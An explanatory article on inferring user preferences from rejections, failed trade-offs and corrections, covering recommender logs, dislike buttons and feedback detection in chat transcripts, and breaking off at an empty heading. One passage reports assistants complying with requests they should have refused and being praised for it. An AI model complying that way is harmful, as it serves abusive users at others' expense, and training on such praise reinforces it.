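# Learning preferences from rejections, failed trade-offs and corrections in dialogue

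## Preferences, behavioural logs and three kinds of negative feedback

Preference learning means estimating what a person values from what they do or say. Recommender systems, which choose the films, products or flats to show someone, depend on it, and so do the language models behind conversational assistants. For most of the history of recommender systems, their builders worked from *behavioural logs*, which record what people clicked, viewed and bought, usually without their reasons. According to *Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems* (Gao, Lei and colleagues, 2021), models built on such histories are poor at determining exactly what a person likes and why. Conversation can reveal some of the reasons, often when a person rejects a suggestion.

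In a hypothetical dialogue, a renter tells an assistant that she needs a one-bedroom flat and works in Croydon, in south London. The assistant suggests flat A, which costs £1,900 a month and is 25 minutes from her office. She replies, "Too expensive." It then offers flat B, which costs £1,600 but is 55 minutes away, and asks whether she would accept the longer journey for the lower rent. She says no. The assistant then sums up her search as a one-bedroom flat for less than £1,900, close to the centre of London. She replies, "Not the centre. Close to my office."

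Searches of this sort are no longer unusual. Swartz (2026), in *How AI is changing the apartment search*, reported on chatbots that answer renters' questions and schedule tours, and on tools that narrow a search to a renter's preferences.

All three of her replies are *negative feedback*, the term used here for rejections, failed trade-offs and corrections. In a *rejection*, a person turns down an option or an answer, with or without a reason. The renter's rejection of flat A is also a *critique* because she names the attribute at fault. In a *failed trade-off*, a person declines a gain on one attribute in exchange for a loss on another, as the renter does when the assistant offers flat B, which has a lower rent but a worse commute. A *correction* states what should replace the assistant's output, as her last message does.

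Human letting agents deliberately propose trade-offs that customers may reject. Shearin and Lieberman, who built a flat-hunting program at the MIT Media Lab, described this practice in *Intelligent Profiling by Example* (2001). A good agent makes near-miss offers, such as asking a customer with a 1,500-dollar budget whether she would pay 1,700 dollars to live in Cambridge, right by a subway stop. Her answer shows whether the budget is firm or negotiable.

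Wording alone does not show which kind of feedback a person has given. "The recommendations are not comedies" could be a neutral description or a complaint from someone who wanted comedies. The prompt for a film recommender in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) has to specify that "not X" in such sentences is a correction, meaning that the user wants X. The renter's "not the centre" has nearly the same form but means that the renter does not want the centre.

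Now suppose she had made the same search on an ordinary listings site.

| Moment in the search | What she tells the assistant | What the site's log might hold |
|---|---|---|
| Flat A: £1,900, 25 minutes | "Too expensive." | Listing A shown and opened; no enquiry |
| Flat B: £1,600, 55 minutes | No to a longer commute for a lower rent | Listing B shown; not opened |
| Summary: "close to the centre" | "Not the centre. Close to my office." | A second search, in a different area |

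The right-hand column is invented, but it follows what large sites store. *Recommending Search Filters To Improve Conversions At Airbnb* (2026) describes search logs that contain queries, the filters people applied and the listings they saw, and booking logs that contain what they booked. *JourneyFormer* (Zha, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking model that Airbnb runs in production. It uses six kinds of event: views, booking requests, bookings, cancellations, reviews and customer-service tickets. Almost 98% of these events are views. For training, the engineers label a listing 1 if the guest books it within seven days of the search and 0 otherwise, and they keep only searches that led to a booking. Flats A and B would both get a 0, and if the renter booked nothing that week, the engineers would drop her search from the data.

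### A preference as a weighted sum

To get from either record to a prediction, one needs a model of what the person wants. The standard one is simple enough to run on a spreadsheet, and some people do. The Seattle Times described a couple who scored the flats they were considering: size carried a weight of 10, a lift 4 and laundry 1, and they worked out a location score from the average length of their ten weekly commutes. Each property of a flat that matters is an *attribute*, each attribute has a *weight*, and the total is the flat's *utility*, a number standing for how much the person values it:

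$$u(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n$$

Here x₁ to xₙ are the attributes of flat x and w₁ to wₙ are the weights.

For the renter, we consider only rent and commute. We measure utility in pounds of monthly rent, so each pound of rent counts as −1, and suppose that each minute of commute bothers her as much as £12 of rent. Flat A then scores −1,900 − (25 × 12) = −2,200, and flat B scores −1,600 − (55 × 12) = −2,260, so she slightly prefers A. Only the difference between the scores matters, so they can be negative. The two flats would tie at £10 a minute, since B saves her £300 and adds 30 minutes to her commute.

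Ranking A above B does not explain why she turned both down, so the model also needs an *acceptance threshold*, the utility a flat must reach before she will take it and stop looking. If she would pay at most £1,600 for a flat 25 minutes from work, her threshold is −1,900. Flat A falls 300 below it and flat B falls 360 below it.

People often have requirements that no other advantage can offset. A renter with a dog, for example, may refuse every flat that bans pets, however cheap. Such *deal-breakers* need different treatment from a weighted sum, which assumes that enough of one good thing can make up for any shortage of another. Jannach, Manzoor and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey on Conversational Recommender Systems* that some systems therefore record the strength of a preference, as a "must" or a "wish".

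A renter's weights also don't matter when one flat is better than another in every respect. In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, Lo (2026) gave three language models pools of up to 120 real New York listings and asked for five recommendations at a time. In 39.0% of cases, the pool held another flat that was cheaper, closer to work and had at least as many bedrooms. A renter who cares only about those three things should prefer the other flat, however she weighs them. Lo warns against generalising from the percentage, which ranged from 17.6% to 51.1% depending on how the pool was made up. A renter who turns down a flat because she has seen one that is better in every respect reveals almost nothing about how she weighs rent against travel, because only options that force a trade-off can show that.

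### One formula for three kinds of feedback

The weights and the threshold are hidden, and the feedback is not, so the inference has to run backwards from one to the other. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single way to do it. They were writing about robots, which can learn from a person who compares two movements, pushes the arm aside, gives an instruction or hits the off switch. Their proposal was to read all of these as choices. The person could have done various things, did one of them, and is likelier to have done it the better its consequences are by her own lights:

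$$P(c \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r_\theta(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta \, r_\theta(c'))} \;\propto\; \exp(\beta \, r_\theta(c))$$

Here c is the piece of feedback, C is the set of things the person could have done, including c, and θ represents her preferences (here, the weights and the threshold). The term r_θ(c) is the value, under θ, of the outcome that c implies. A sentence or a push has no utility of its own, so someone first has to decide which outcome it implies, a step that Jeon and colleagues call grounding.

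β measures how consistently the person acts on her preferences. At β = 0 she picks at random. As β grows she settles on the best available option every time, and the formula hardens into a plain inequality: whatever she chose is worth at least as much to her as everything else in C. A negative β would describe someone who leans towards the worst option. Jeon and colleagues also offer a reason for using the exponential at all. Suppose only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some average amount, because she takes what is good enough, and build in no other assumption about her. The least committal probability distribution that fits this description is the one above, and the larger the shortfall, the smaller the β.

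When the renter rejected flat A, she chose between accepting it, which is worth u(A) to her, and walking away, which is worth her threshold. One guess is that she would pay at most £1,600 for a flat like A, so taking it would leave her £300 worse off than walking away. Another is that she would pay up to £2,000, so taking it would leave her £100 better off. With β set to 1 for each £100 of difference, the formula gives a 95% chance of refusal under the first guess and 27% under the second. If the two guesses looked equally likely beforehand, her refusal raises the probability of the first to 78% by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each guess's prior probability by the chance of refusal under that guess, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

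With a β of 0.1, the same refusal barely changes the estimate. The chances become 57% and 48%, and the first guess ends up at 55%. How much a single "no" should change an estimate therefore depends heavily on β, which nobody observes directly.

Her words give more information than a bare refusal would. Jeon and colleagues take the value of a phrase to be the average value of the outcomes that fit it. She said "too expensive", which points towards cheaper flats, when she could have said "too far", which points towards nearer ones. Her choice suggests that she would prefer a typical cheaper flat to a typical nearer one, which is evidence about her weights as well as her threshold.

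The likelihoods of several pieces of feedback can be multiplied together, each with its own β, if the pieces are independent given θ. That assumption seems doubtful in a live conversation, because the renter hears about flat B moments after refusing flat A, and impatience with the assistant could affect both answers.

### What else she could have done

Everything in the formula is relative to C, the set of alternatives, which is seldom written down. When a person chooses between two pictures, the alternatives are visible, but a system that receives a refusal or correction has to guess them. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that hears "Do not go into the water". The robot could comply by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have said so. A robot that takes account of this unsaid alternative will not simply freeze.

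The failed trade-off over flat B is ambiguous in the same way. If her alternative was to take flat A, then declining B showed that she minds a minute of commuting more than £10 of rent. If her alternative was to keep looking, we can't infer this. A renter who minds each minute only half as much, at £5, would value flat B at −1,875 and flat A at −2,025, so she would prefer B, the flat with the long commute. With a threshold of −1,800, she would still refuse it. Since the real renter had already turned A down, the second reading seems safer, though she might also have been comparing B with A.

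Interpreting a correction requires deciding which options she was choosing between. On a narrow reading, she chose between the assistant's summary and her own version, which shows only that she prefers hers. On a wide reading, she could have changed any part of the summary, so she endorsed "less than £1,900" by leaving it alone. The wide reading lets us infer more from the same message, but the inference is wrong if she had simply stopped reading before that phrase.

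Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, larger one beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. They also ran simulations in small grid worlds, where a robot inferred what a simulated person valued from the routes she demonstrated. In the randomised trials, the median loss from a wrong assumption was zero, whichever way the assumption was wrong. But some losses were very large, and in the worst cases the robot inferred the opposite of what the person valued. No real person took part, so these results show only what can go wrong. They are still a good reason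 to record the *shown set*, the options a person actually saw when choosing or refusing, along with the answer. A chat transcript often preserves this set because it includes the assistant's offers.

### One person or everyone

An estimate of this kind can serve the person who gave the feedback. In Shearin and Lieberman's program, a renter dragged features of sample flats into a profile with six positive and six negative slots, and the program re-ranked the remaining flats for her alone. Current assistants tend to keep the profile as text. In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), an assistant writes notes on a user's preferences for use in later conversations. A rubric scores the notes from 0 to 3 for how much they capture, with a check that they contain only what the user said. A profile can also combine logs and conversation. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (Ntimane and Cunha, 2026)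 describes the assistant of QuintoAndar, a Latin American housing marketplace, where a language model summarises what each user is looking for. Clicks count as weak evidence, and favourites and scheduled visits count as stronger evidence. Where the sources conflict, the most recent and most explicit statement in the conversation takes precedence.

The other use is to improve one model for all its users. The Airbnb ranker does this with logs, learning from the journeys of many guests. To learn from conversations, the developer first has to convert reactions into training data. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) uses a language model to decide whether the user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result, setting aside sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for the effort. If the verdict is clear, the model scores the assistant's attempt at 100, 80, 20 or 0, from exactly right to wrong. Other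 methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train on pairs made up of a rejected answer and a better one for the same request.

The renter's reply "too expensive" belongs in her own profile, because as a lesson for everyone it would push cheaper flats at people who can afford more. Her correction is suitable as a general lesson, because she had told the assistant where she works and it wrote "close to the centre" anyway, a mistake any user would want fixed.

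## How negative feedback in conversation differs from clicks and purchases

A listings site's log of the renter's search would not show whether she disliked flats A and B, and would show even less about the many flats that never came up. Most behavioural logs are *one-class data*, meaning they contain many examples of what people chose and no confirmed examples of what they turned down.

### Treating silence as weak evidence

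Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, built a recommender for television shows from viewing records. Someone who never watched a show may dislike it, may not know it exists or may have been out when it aired. Recommenders trained on star ratings usually ignored every item a person had not rated. Doing the same with viewing records would have left only positive examples, and a model could fit those perfectly by predicting that everybody likes everything.

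Their solution was to keep the unwatched shows but trust them less. For each user u and show i, r_ui measures how much the user watched: 0.7 for 70% of the show, 2 for two full viewings. The preference p_ui is 1 if r_ui is above zero and 0 otherwise. A separate number expresses how much confidence to place in that preference:

$$c_{ui} = 1 + \alpha r_{ui}$$

The constant α sets how fast confidence grows with viewing, and 40 worked well in their experiments. A show that the user never watched gets a confidence of 1, a show watched once gets 41, and a show watched twice gets 81. The model then describes each user by a list of numbers x_u and each show by a list y_i, and predicts the preference by multiplying the two lists together. It looks for the lists that minimise

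$$\sum_{u,i} c_{ui}\,(p_{ui} - x_u^\top y_i)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_u \lVert x_u\rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert y_i\rVert^2\Big)$$

where the λ term discourages extreme values. An error about a show that someone watched once costs 41 times as much as an equal error about a show she never watched. The model can therefore give a high score to an unwatched show at little cost, and those high-scoring unwatched shows become its recommendations.

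The weights also help with misleading positives, because these seldom repeat. A viewer may have fallen asleep with the television on, or a shopper may have bought a present for someone else. Still, the formula can't distinguish a show the viewer loathes from one she has never heard of. It gives both a confidence of 1, which only limits the harm from confusing them.

Researchers still use this set-up. In *Leveraging Language Semantics for Collaborative Filtering with TextGCN and TextGCN-MLP*, Chernov, Wahab and Novitskij (2025) enter a 1 where a user has interacted with an item and a 0 everywhere else, and draw their negative examples from the zeros.

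Negatives can also be too plentiful if the operator counts every recommendation that people passed over. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2018), some of whom worked at the Chinese retailer JD.com, warned in *Recommendations with Negative Feedback via Pairwise Deep Reinforcement Learning* that there was so much more negative feedback than positive that it could bury the positive. So most logs are short of *reliable* negatives.

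### What the shopper saw and what she knew

People can click only on what a site shows them, so a flat at the top of the page gets clicks partly because it is at the top. This distortion is called *exposure bias*. To correct for it, an analyst needs to know which items each person was shown, and some logs record this. *Sequential Search Models* (2021) uses data from the travel site Expedia that include the ordered list of hotels each shopper received. Expedia sorted some of the lists at random, which lets researchers separate the effect of a high position from the appeal of the hotel.

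Even a complete record of the options a shopper was shown leaves out what she knew about each one. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2022) notes that a hotel's location score was the only attribute missing from Expedia's list page, so shoppers had to click to find it. According to Chicago Booth Review's *How to Decipher What Online Shoppers Value* (2026), the economists Jason Abaluck, Giovanni Compiani and Fan Zhang analysed purchases by more than 54,000 Expedia travellers and found that a standard model underestimated how much they valued location. In purchase data, someone who books a badly located hotel without checking its location looks the same as someone who doesn't mind where she stays.

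The same researchers tested the idea on 196 people, who each chose one e-book from three, 20 times over. Each book had a random price of $11 to $15 and a random discount. In five of the rounds everyone could see the discounts, and people responded to the final price. In the other fifteen they had to spend part of a $15 credit to see a discount. In those rounds they seemed to care less about discounts than about prices, because in many cases they had not looked. The researchers correct for this with a statistical method that isolates the choices of shoppers who behave as if fully informed, without assuming that everyone is or that everyone searches in the same way.

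A renter could reject a flat without knowing that it is next to a station, whether she is talking to an assistant or clicking through listings. But in conversation she may ask about the station or give a reason that turns out to be false, which a log of clicks and purchases would not record. The assistant can then give her the correct information and offer the flat again.

### Clicking on something without wanting more of it

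Even when the shopper knows what she is looking at, she may click for reasons that have little to do with liking it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared behaviour with considered opinion on Twitter, now X. In February 2023 the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent reading. The researchers shuffled the two sets together and asked, for each tweet, whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

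Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, but users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower.

Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a survey of 715 X users about their values, which the researchers compared with the posts in their feeds. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts in line with them. The researchers blame engagement-based ranking, because people often engage with posts they disagree with and the ranking gives particular weight to replies. An angry reply may explicitly reject a post, yet the algorithm counts it as a reason to show more posts like it. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) instead let people set their own weights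 on a list of values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, these feeds differed substantially from the engagement-driven ones.

Asking people what they want also has drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by users' stated preferences, the timeline became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, so a larger pool might have included civil tweets from that side.

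### How much one answer is worth

A click can contain more information than a refusal. Suppose the renter sees ten flats and picks one. If the site recorded which flats it showed and she read the whole list, her choice gives nine comparisons, one between the chosen flat and each of the others. The other 36 of the 45 possible pairs remain uncompared, so the order of the nine flats she didn't pick is unknown. If she read only the first three listings, only two of the nine comparisons are real. If the site didn't record which flats it showed, the log contains one positive example and no comparisons.

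When a user refuses flat A and says nothing more, the assistant learns only that A fell below her acceptance threshold, not how it compares with any other flat. A choice among ten equally likely flats provides about 3.3 bits of information. A bare yes or no provides at most one bit, when both answers are equally likely, and much less when the assistant could have guessed the answer.

This changes when the user gives a reason. Suppose the assistant has two flats left to offer. Flat C rents for £1,500 and is 60 minutes from her office, while flat D rents for £1,950 and is 15 minutes away. The assistant has not determined whether a minute of commuting bothers her as much as £8 of rent or £12.

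| Cost of a minute's commute | Utility of flat C | Utility of flat D | Better flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| £8 | −1,980 | −2,070 | C |
| £12 | −2,220 | −2,130 | D |

If the assistant leans towards the £12 estimate, it plans to offer flat D next. It has little cause to change that plan if she refuses flat A without giving a reason, although D costs £50 more than A. Saying that A is "too expensive" favours the £8 estimate and moves C ahead of D, even though she has not yet seen either flat. "Too far" would have kept D first.

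### Platforms that collect dislikes

Many platforms collect explicit negative feedback through buttons marked "Dislike" or "Not interested". The platforms receive very large numbers of these rejections, but without reasons, and for years users complained that the buttons did nothing.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, tested YouTube's feedback buttons with 22,722 volunteers and published the results in *Does this button work?* (2022). As Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* explains, a browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to five groups. In four groups, clicking the button sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals, and in the control group it sent nothing. Research assistants then judged about 40,000 pairs of a rejected video and a later recommendation, and counted the recommendation as bad if the two were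 too similar.

Compared with the control group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removing the video from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. These figures come from pairs of videos that a model judged likely to be similar. Only about 2.3% of all recommendations in the control group were bad, so the buttons failed on a small share of what people saw. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* also concedes that one click need not suppress a whole topic, and that what people watched afterwards may have justified recommending similar videos.

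Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used automated accounts that first watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics, and then repeatedly tried to remove it from their recommendations. In their data, gathered in August 2022, "Not interested" was the most effective control and removed 88% of the topic from the homepage, whereas it was the weakest control in Mozilla's test. None of the controls had much effect on the recommendations beside a playing video.

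The two studies measured different things. The automated accounts pressed the button whenever the topic appeared and never watched it again, while Mozilla's volunteers pressed it when they felt like it and carried on using YouTube. The button probably worked for people who were more persistent than most. Of the 300 American users Liu and colleagues surveyed, 44% didn't know it existed.

#### Training on dislikes

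A recommender may also respond weakly because its training never penalised it for showing unwanted items. Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, nearly all of them at Google, changed the training of a recommender on a short-form content platform with billions of users. Their model handles retrieval, the stage that picks hundreds of candidates for a later stage to rank. It estimates p(y|s), the probability of recommending item y to a user whose history is s. They trained it to minimise

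$$-\sum_{\text{liked}} r_i \log p(y_i \mid s_i) \;-\; \sum_{\text{disliked}} w_i \log\big(1 - p(y_i \mid s_i)\big)$$

where r_i and w_i are weights. The first sum rewards the model for recommending items that people responded to well, and the second for *not* recommending items that they disliked. A simpler method would be to put disliked items in the first sum with a negative weight. But then the updates grow without limit as the probability of a disliked item approaches zero, which can wreck the training. The second sum avoids this.

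In a live experiment on the homepage, the new model cut the dislike rate by 2.44% and repeated dislikes of the same creator by 9.60%. When the model received past dislikes as an input but was not penalised for recommending disliked items, the dislike rate fell by only 0.34%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also tried treating skipped items as negative feedback in the platform's immersive feed, and their measure of enjoyment rose by 0.40%.

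In 2,000 simulations, a user reached the 50th item and either disliked it or didn't, with the same history in both cases. A single dislike cut the share of next recommendations from the same creator by 64.1% and from the same cluster of content by 60.8%. The effects in the live system were far smaller, probably in part because its later stages already filtered out much of what people had disliked.

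#### Newer measurements

The best recent test of negative feedback was on TikTok. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) built automated accounts for the mobile app and found a way to copy one account's viewing history to another. This let them compare accounts that had the same history but then behaved differently. In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure is close to the level for an account with no interest in cooking.

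In fifteen trials across cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button beat skipping in ten and did about as well in the other five. After 200 videos, some accounts stopped objecting and went back to watching the topic. The topic returned in eleven of fifteen trials for accounts that had skipped, and in five of fifteen for accounts that had used the button. This may be welcome if the person has changed her mind, but for someone trying to give up betting videos, a weak moment can cancel an explicit request. QuintoAndar's housing assistant instead puts explicit statements above clicks.

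Kaplan and colleagues don't claim that real users would get the same results, since their accounts had an unusually narrow focus. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) gives another reason for caution. TikTok's records of that study's automated accounts had almost exactly the right viewing histories but were missing most of the likes and follows. The problem seemed to come from actions taken through the website, so it may not have affected Kaplan and colleagues' newer study, which used the mobile app.

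Users also can't object to the overall mix of videos with a button attached to one of them. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults judged a news feed by its overall balance and range of viewpoints rather than post by post. A user can easily tell an assistant "Fewer of these, please," but no single click has the same meaning.

### Where conversation falls short

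Few people complain, in chat or anywhere else, and those who do may differ from those who don't. An assistant that learns only from complaints will therefore learn most about its more outspoken users. Other users' silence is as hard to interpret as an unopened listing in a log. If the renter stops replying after flat B, she may have found somewhere to live, lost patience or taken a break.

Lei, He and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation-Action-Reflection*, built a conversational recommender in which a session ends when the user accepts an item or leaves out of impatience. When the user rejects a list of recommendations, the system treats every item on it as a negative example. That is reasonable if she read the whole list. But if she only glanced at the first two items before typing "no", the system also counts the rest as negatives, even though she might have liked some of them. This is a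 form of exposure bias.

Politeness causes a different kind of error. "That looks nice, I'll have a think" is often a refusal, but a system that takes it literally would record it as interest. *Learning through Discernment* avoids this by discarding hedged replies and thanks, which also excludes the politest refusals from the training data.

The renter could refuse only the flats that the assistant offered, just as a shopper can click only on the listings a site displays. The system of Lei and colleagues decides whether to ask about an attribute or recommend something based partly on which attributes the user will probably like. This saves the user time, but it also means that the system seldom tests its predictions about what she dislikes. An assistant could occasionally offer a flat at random, as Expedia did with its lists. However, a shopper can glance past a random hotel on a long page,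 while a random flat in a conversation uses up a whole turn and some of the renter's patience.

| | Behavioural logs | Negative feedback in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Nearly everyone who uses the service, but few reliable negatives | Only people who talk to the assistant and are willing to object |
| Reasons | Usually absent; a click may come from liking, anger or accident | Sometimes stated, though possibly softened or based on a wrong belief |
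| Bias | Favours items that the site displayed prominently and attributes that shoppers could see without effort | Favours outspoken users, and covers only what the assistant offered or asked about |
| Cost | No extra effort for the user; cheap to collect in bulk | Takes the user's time and patience; someone or something must interpret the words |
| Timing | Clicks arrive at once, but a purchase may come days later or never | Arrives during the search, while the assistant can still change its next offer |

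## Finding rejections and corrections in transcripts

Chat services often let people rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but *DRIFT* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give explicit ratings. Most objections appear only as ordinary sentences in the conversation. Before anyone can learn from them, a program has to find them and work out what kind of reaction each one is.

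Most of the research uses two public collections of about a million conversations each. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site that people visit to compare chatbots. WildChat comes from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their chats, so it is closer to everyday use. Both contain conversations with models that are now several years old.

### From a transcript to labelled spans

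Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, used the language model Mixtral-8x7B to detect feedback. They first dropped every conversation with only one user message, since it can't contain a reaction to an answer. They gave the model each remaining conversation along with definitions of five types of feedback. The model had to copy out the user's words that reacted to the assistant's previous answer and name the type of feedback. A script then checked that the copied words occurred in a user's message and that the label was one of the five, and discarded anything that failed.

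The table shows the five types, with invented examples of how someone who had asked for a vegetarian lasagne for six might react to the recipe they were given. The last column gives the number of cases one of the researchers found by reading LMSYS conversations.

| Type | What the user does | Example | Cases found by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Repeats the request or words it differently | "I need a lasagne with no meat, for six people." | 37 |
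| Error with correction | Points out an error and says how to fix it | "There's beef in this. Use lentils." | 18 |
| Error without correction | Says only that the answer is wrong | "That's not right." | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | Asks for something that the answer should have included | "How long does it go in the oven?" | 24 |
| Praise | Thanks the assistant or approves the answer | "Perfect, thank you!" | 9 |

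The renter's "Not the centre. Close to my office" plainly points out an error and corrects it. Her other two replies fit the five types less well. She says "Too expensive" without suggesting that the assistant made a mistake, and her "no" to flat B answers its question. A detector limited to these types could miss both replies. Anyone who wants to collect failed trade-offs would have to add a label for them.

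The definitions were essential. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed them and asked the model to find any text that showed how satisfied the user was, it returned 693 spans, none of which matched the hand-labelled feedback. Many were opening requests, which can't be reactions because the assistant hadn't answered yet. Asking the model to rate its confidence didn't help, since it gave more than 96% of its findings the top score of 5.

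### How often people object

In the hand count, 77 of 223 conversations, about a third, contained feedback. People seem to have complained less to older chatbots. In a sample of 100 conversations from 2019, the chatbot made 48 errors and users gave only 11 pieces of negative feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that people now expect more of assistants and talk to them more naturally.

Estimates of the amount of feedback in WildChat vary widely. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to look for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, jokes and following the assistant's advice, and nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision and pointing out a factual error. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort messages into new requests, retries with feedback, retries without feedback, and praise. *User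 Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) applied the five types of feedback by hand to every user message after the first in 34 randomly chosen conversations.

| Source | Who or what did the labelling | Result for WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Mixtral | 48.5% of 1,000 conversations contain feedback |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4 | 12.8% of 148,715 conversations contain a sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction |
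| Jin and colleagues | GPT-4o | 36% of messages after the first are retries with feedback |
| Liu and colleagues | The researchers | 165 of 179 messages after the first contain feedback |

The figures differ partly because one row may count conversations and another messages, but differences in how feedback is defined probably matter more. Under the five types, a request for a missing detail is feedback, and almost any follow-up in a long conversation can look like such a request. Shi and colleagues also gave GPT-4 separate labels for users who refine an unclear request and users who simply continue the topic. A percentage of chats containing feedback therefore means little without the definition used.

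Complaints outnumber praise in every count, but the ratio varies. The hand count of LMSYS had 92 negative cases and 9 positive ones. In Jin and colleagues' data, retries with feedback made up 26.51% of all user messages and praise 1.25%, a ratio of about 21 to 1. Shi and colleagues, who define satisfaction much more broadly, found 13,582 conversations with dissatisfaction and 5,447 with satisfaction.

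People have more practical reason to complain than to thank the assistant, because a correction may get them a better answer. Many satisfied users leave without comment. Among 88,920 unique conversations with WildFeedback labels, Wang and colleagues picked out only 491 in which a user went from dissatisfied to satisfied after the assistant revised its answer. Many other users may have got what they wanted and left without saying so.

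### How well detectors agree with people

Researchers usually report a detector's *precision*, the share of its findings that are correct, and its *recall*, the share of the real cases that it finds.

| Detector | What it had to find | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral (Don-Yehiya and colleagues) | Any feedback, LMSYS | 43% | 58% |
| GPT-4o-mini (Liu and colleagues) | Any feedback, both collections | 61% | 36% |
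| GPT-4 (Shi and colleagues) | Dissatisfaction, WildChat | 83% | 48% |
| GPT-4 (Shi and colleagues) | Satisfaction, WildChat | 73% | 74% |

Mixtral marked 134 spans, 58 of them correctly. It never confused praise with a complaint, but it often chose the wrong type of complaint, and its precision falls to 28% if the type must also be correct. GPT-4o-mini did worse than its precision suggests. In the fully labelled conversations, it correctly classified only 42% of messages as containing feedback or not. Marking every message as feedback would have been more accurate, because at least two-thirds of them contained some.

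GPT-4 gave fewer false positives, but it missed about half of the dissatisfied messages. For satisfied messages, its false positives and misses roughly cancelled out, so the real gap between complaints and praise is probably wider than in the WildFeedback counts.

Newer models may well do better, but human labels are themselves uncertain, so a detector that disagrees with a person about a complaint isn't always wrong. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On whether a message contains feedback at all, two readers reached 0.65 in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' check and 0.70 in Liu and colleagues', where agreement was only 0.60 when the readers also had to name the type of feedback. Shi and colleagues' human experts reached 0.70 on satisfaction and 0.54 on dissatisfaction, and GPT-4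 agreed with people almost as well, at 0.69 and 0.50.

### When people complain, and why

Negative feedback becomes more common as a conversation goes on. In Liu and colleagues' random WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS, the proportion rose from 43 of 74 to 24 of 25, but these figures need some caution because Liu and colleagues reused conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern across WildChat, where retries with feedback made up 83.15% of messages after the fifth turn.

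This doesn't show that answers get worse over time. Satisfied people tend to stop early, so long conversations come disproportionately from people still trying to get a usable answer.

To find out what provokes complaints, Liu and colleagues compared requests that led to negative feedback, requests that led to praise and requests chosen at random. They sampled 1,000 of each from both collections and tested three possible causes other than a bad answer.

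Refusals to help don't appear to explain why people complain to the assistant. They were rare, at about 2.5% of answers in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and were no more common before complaints than before other messages.

The researchers also looked at whether hostile or offensive users complain more. In LMSYS, requests that led to complaints were slightly more toxic than random ones, but in WildChat there was no significant difference. The most toxic requests tended to be those that led to praise. The researchers read some of these and found users praising the assistant for complying with requests it should have refused, so training on praise can be dangerous.

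Vague requests may explain some complaints in LMSYS, where people were testing chatbots, but apparently not in WildChat, where people were using one for their own tasks. Liu and colleagues scored requests on seven qualities, such as specificity. In LMSYS, requests that led to complaints averaged 0.23, compared with 0.31 for random requests. In WildChat, the averages were almost identical, at 0.32 and 0.31.

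The researchers conclude that most negative feedback is roughly what it appears to be, a response to an unsatisfactory answer. This seems plausible, but they reached it by ruling out other explanations, and the groups they compared came from the same unreliable detector. If the detector put many requests in the wrong group, real differences between the groups would look smaller than they are.

### Messages that detectors misread

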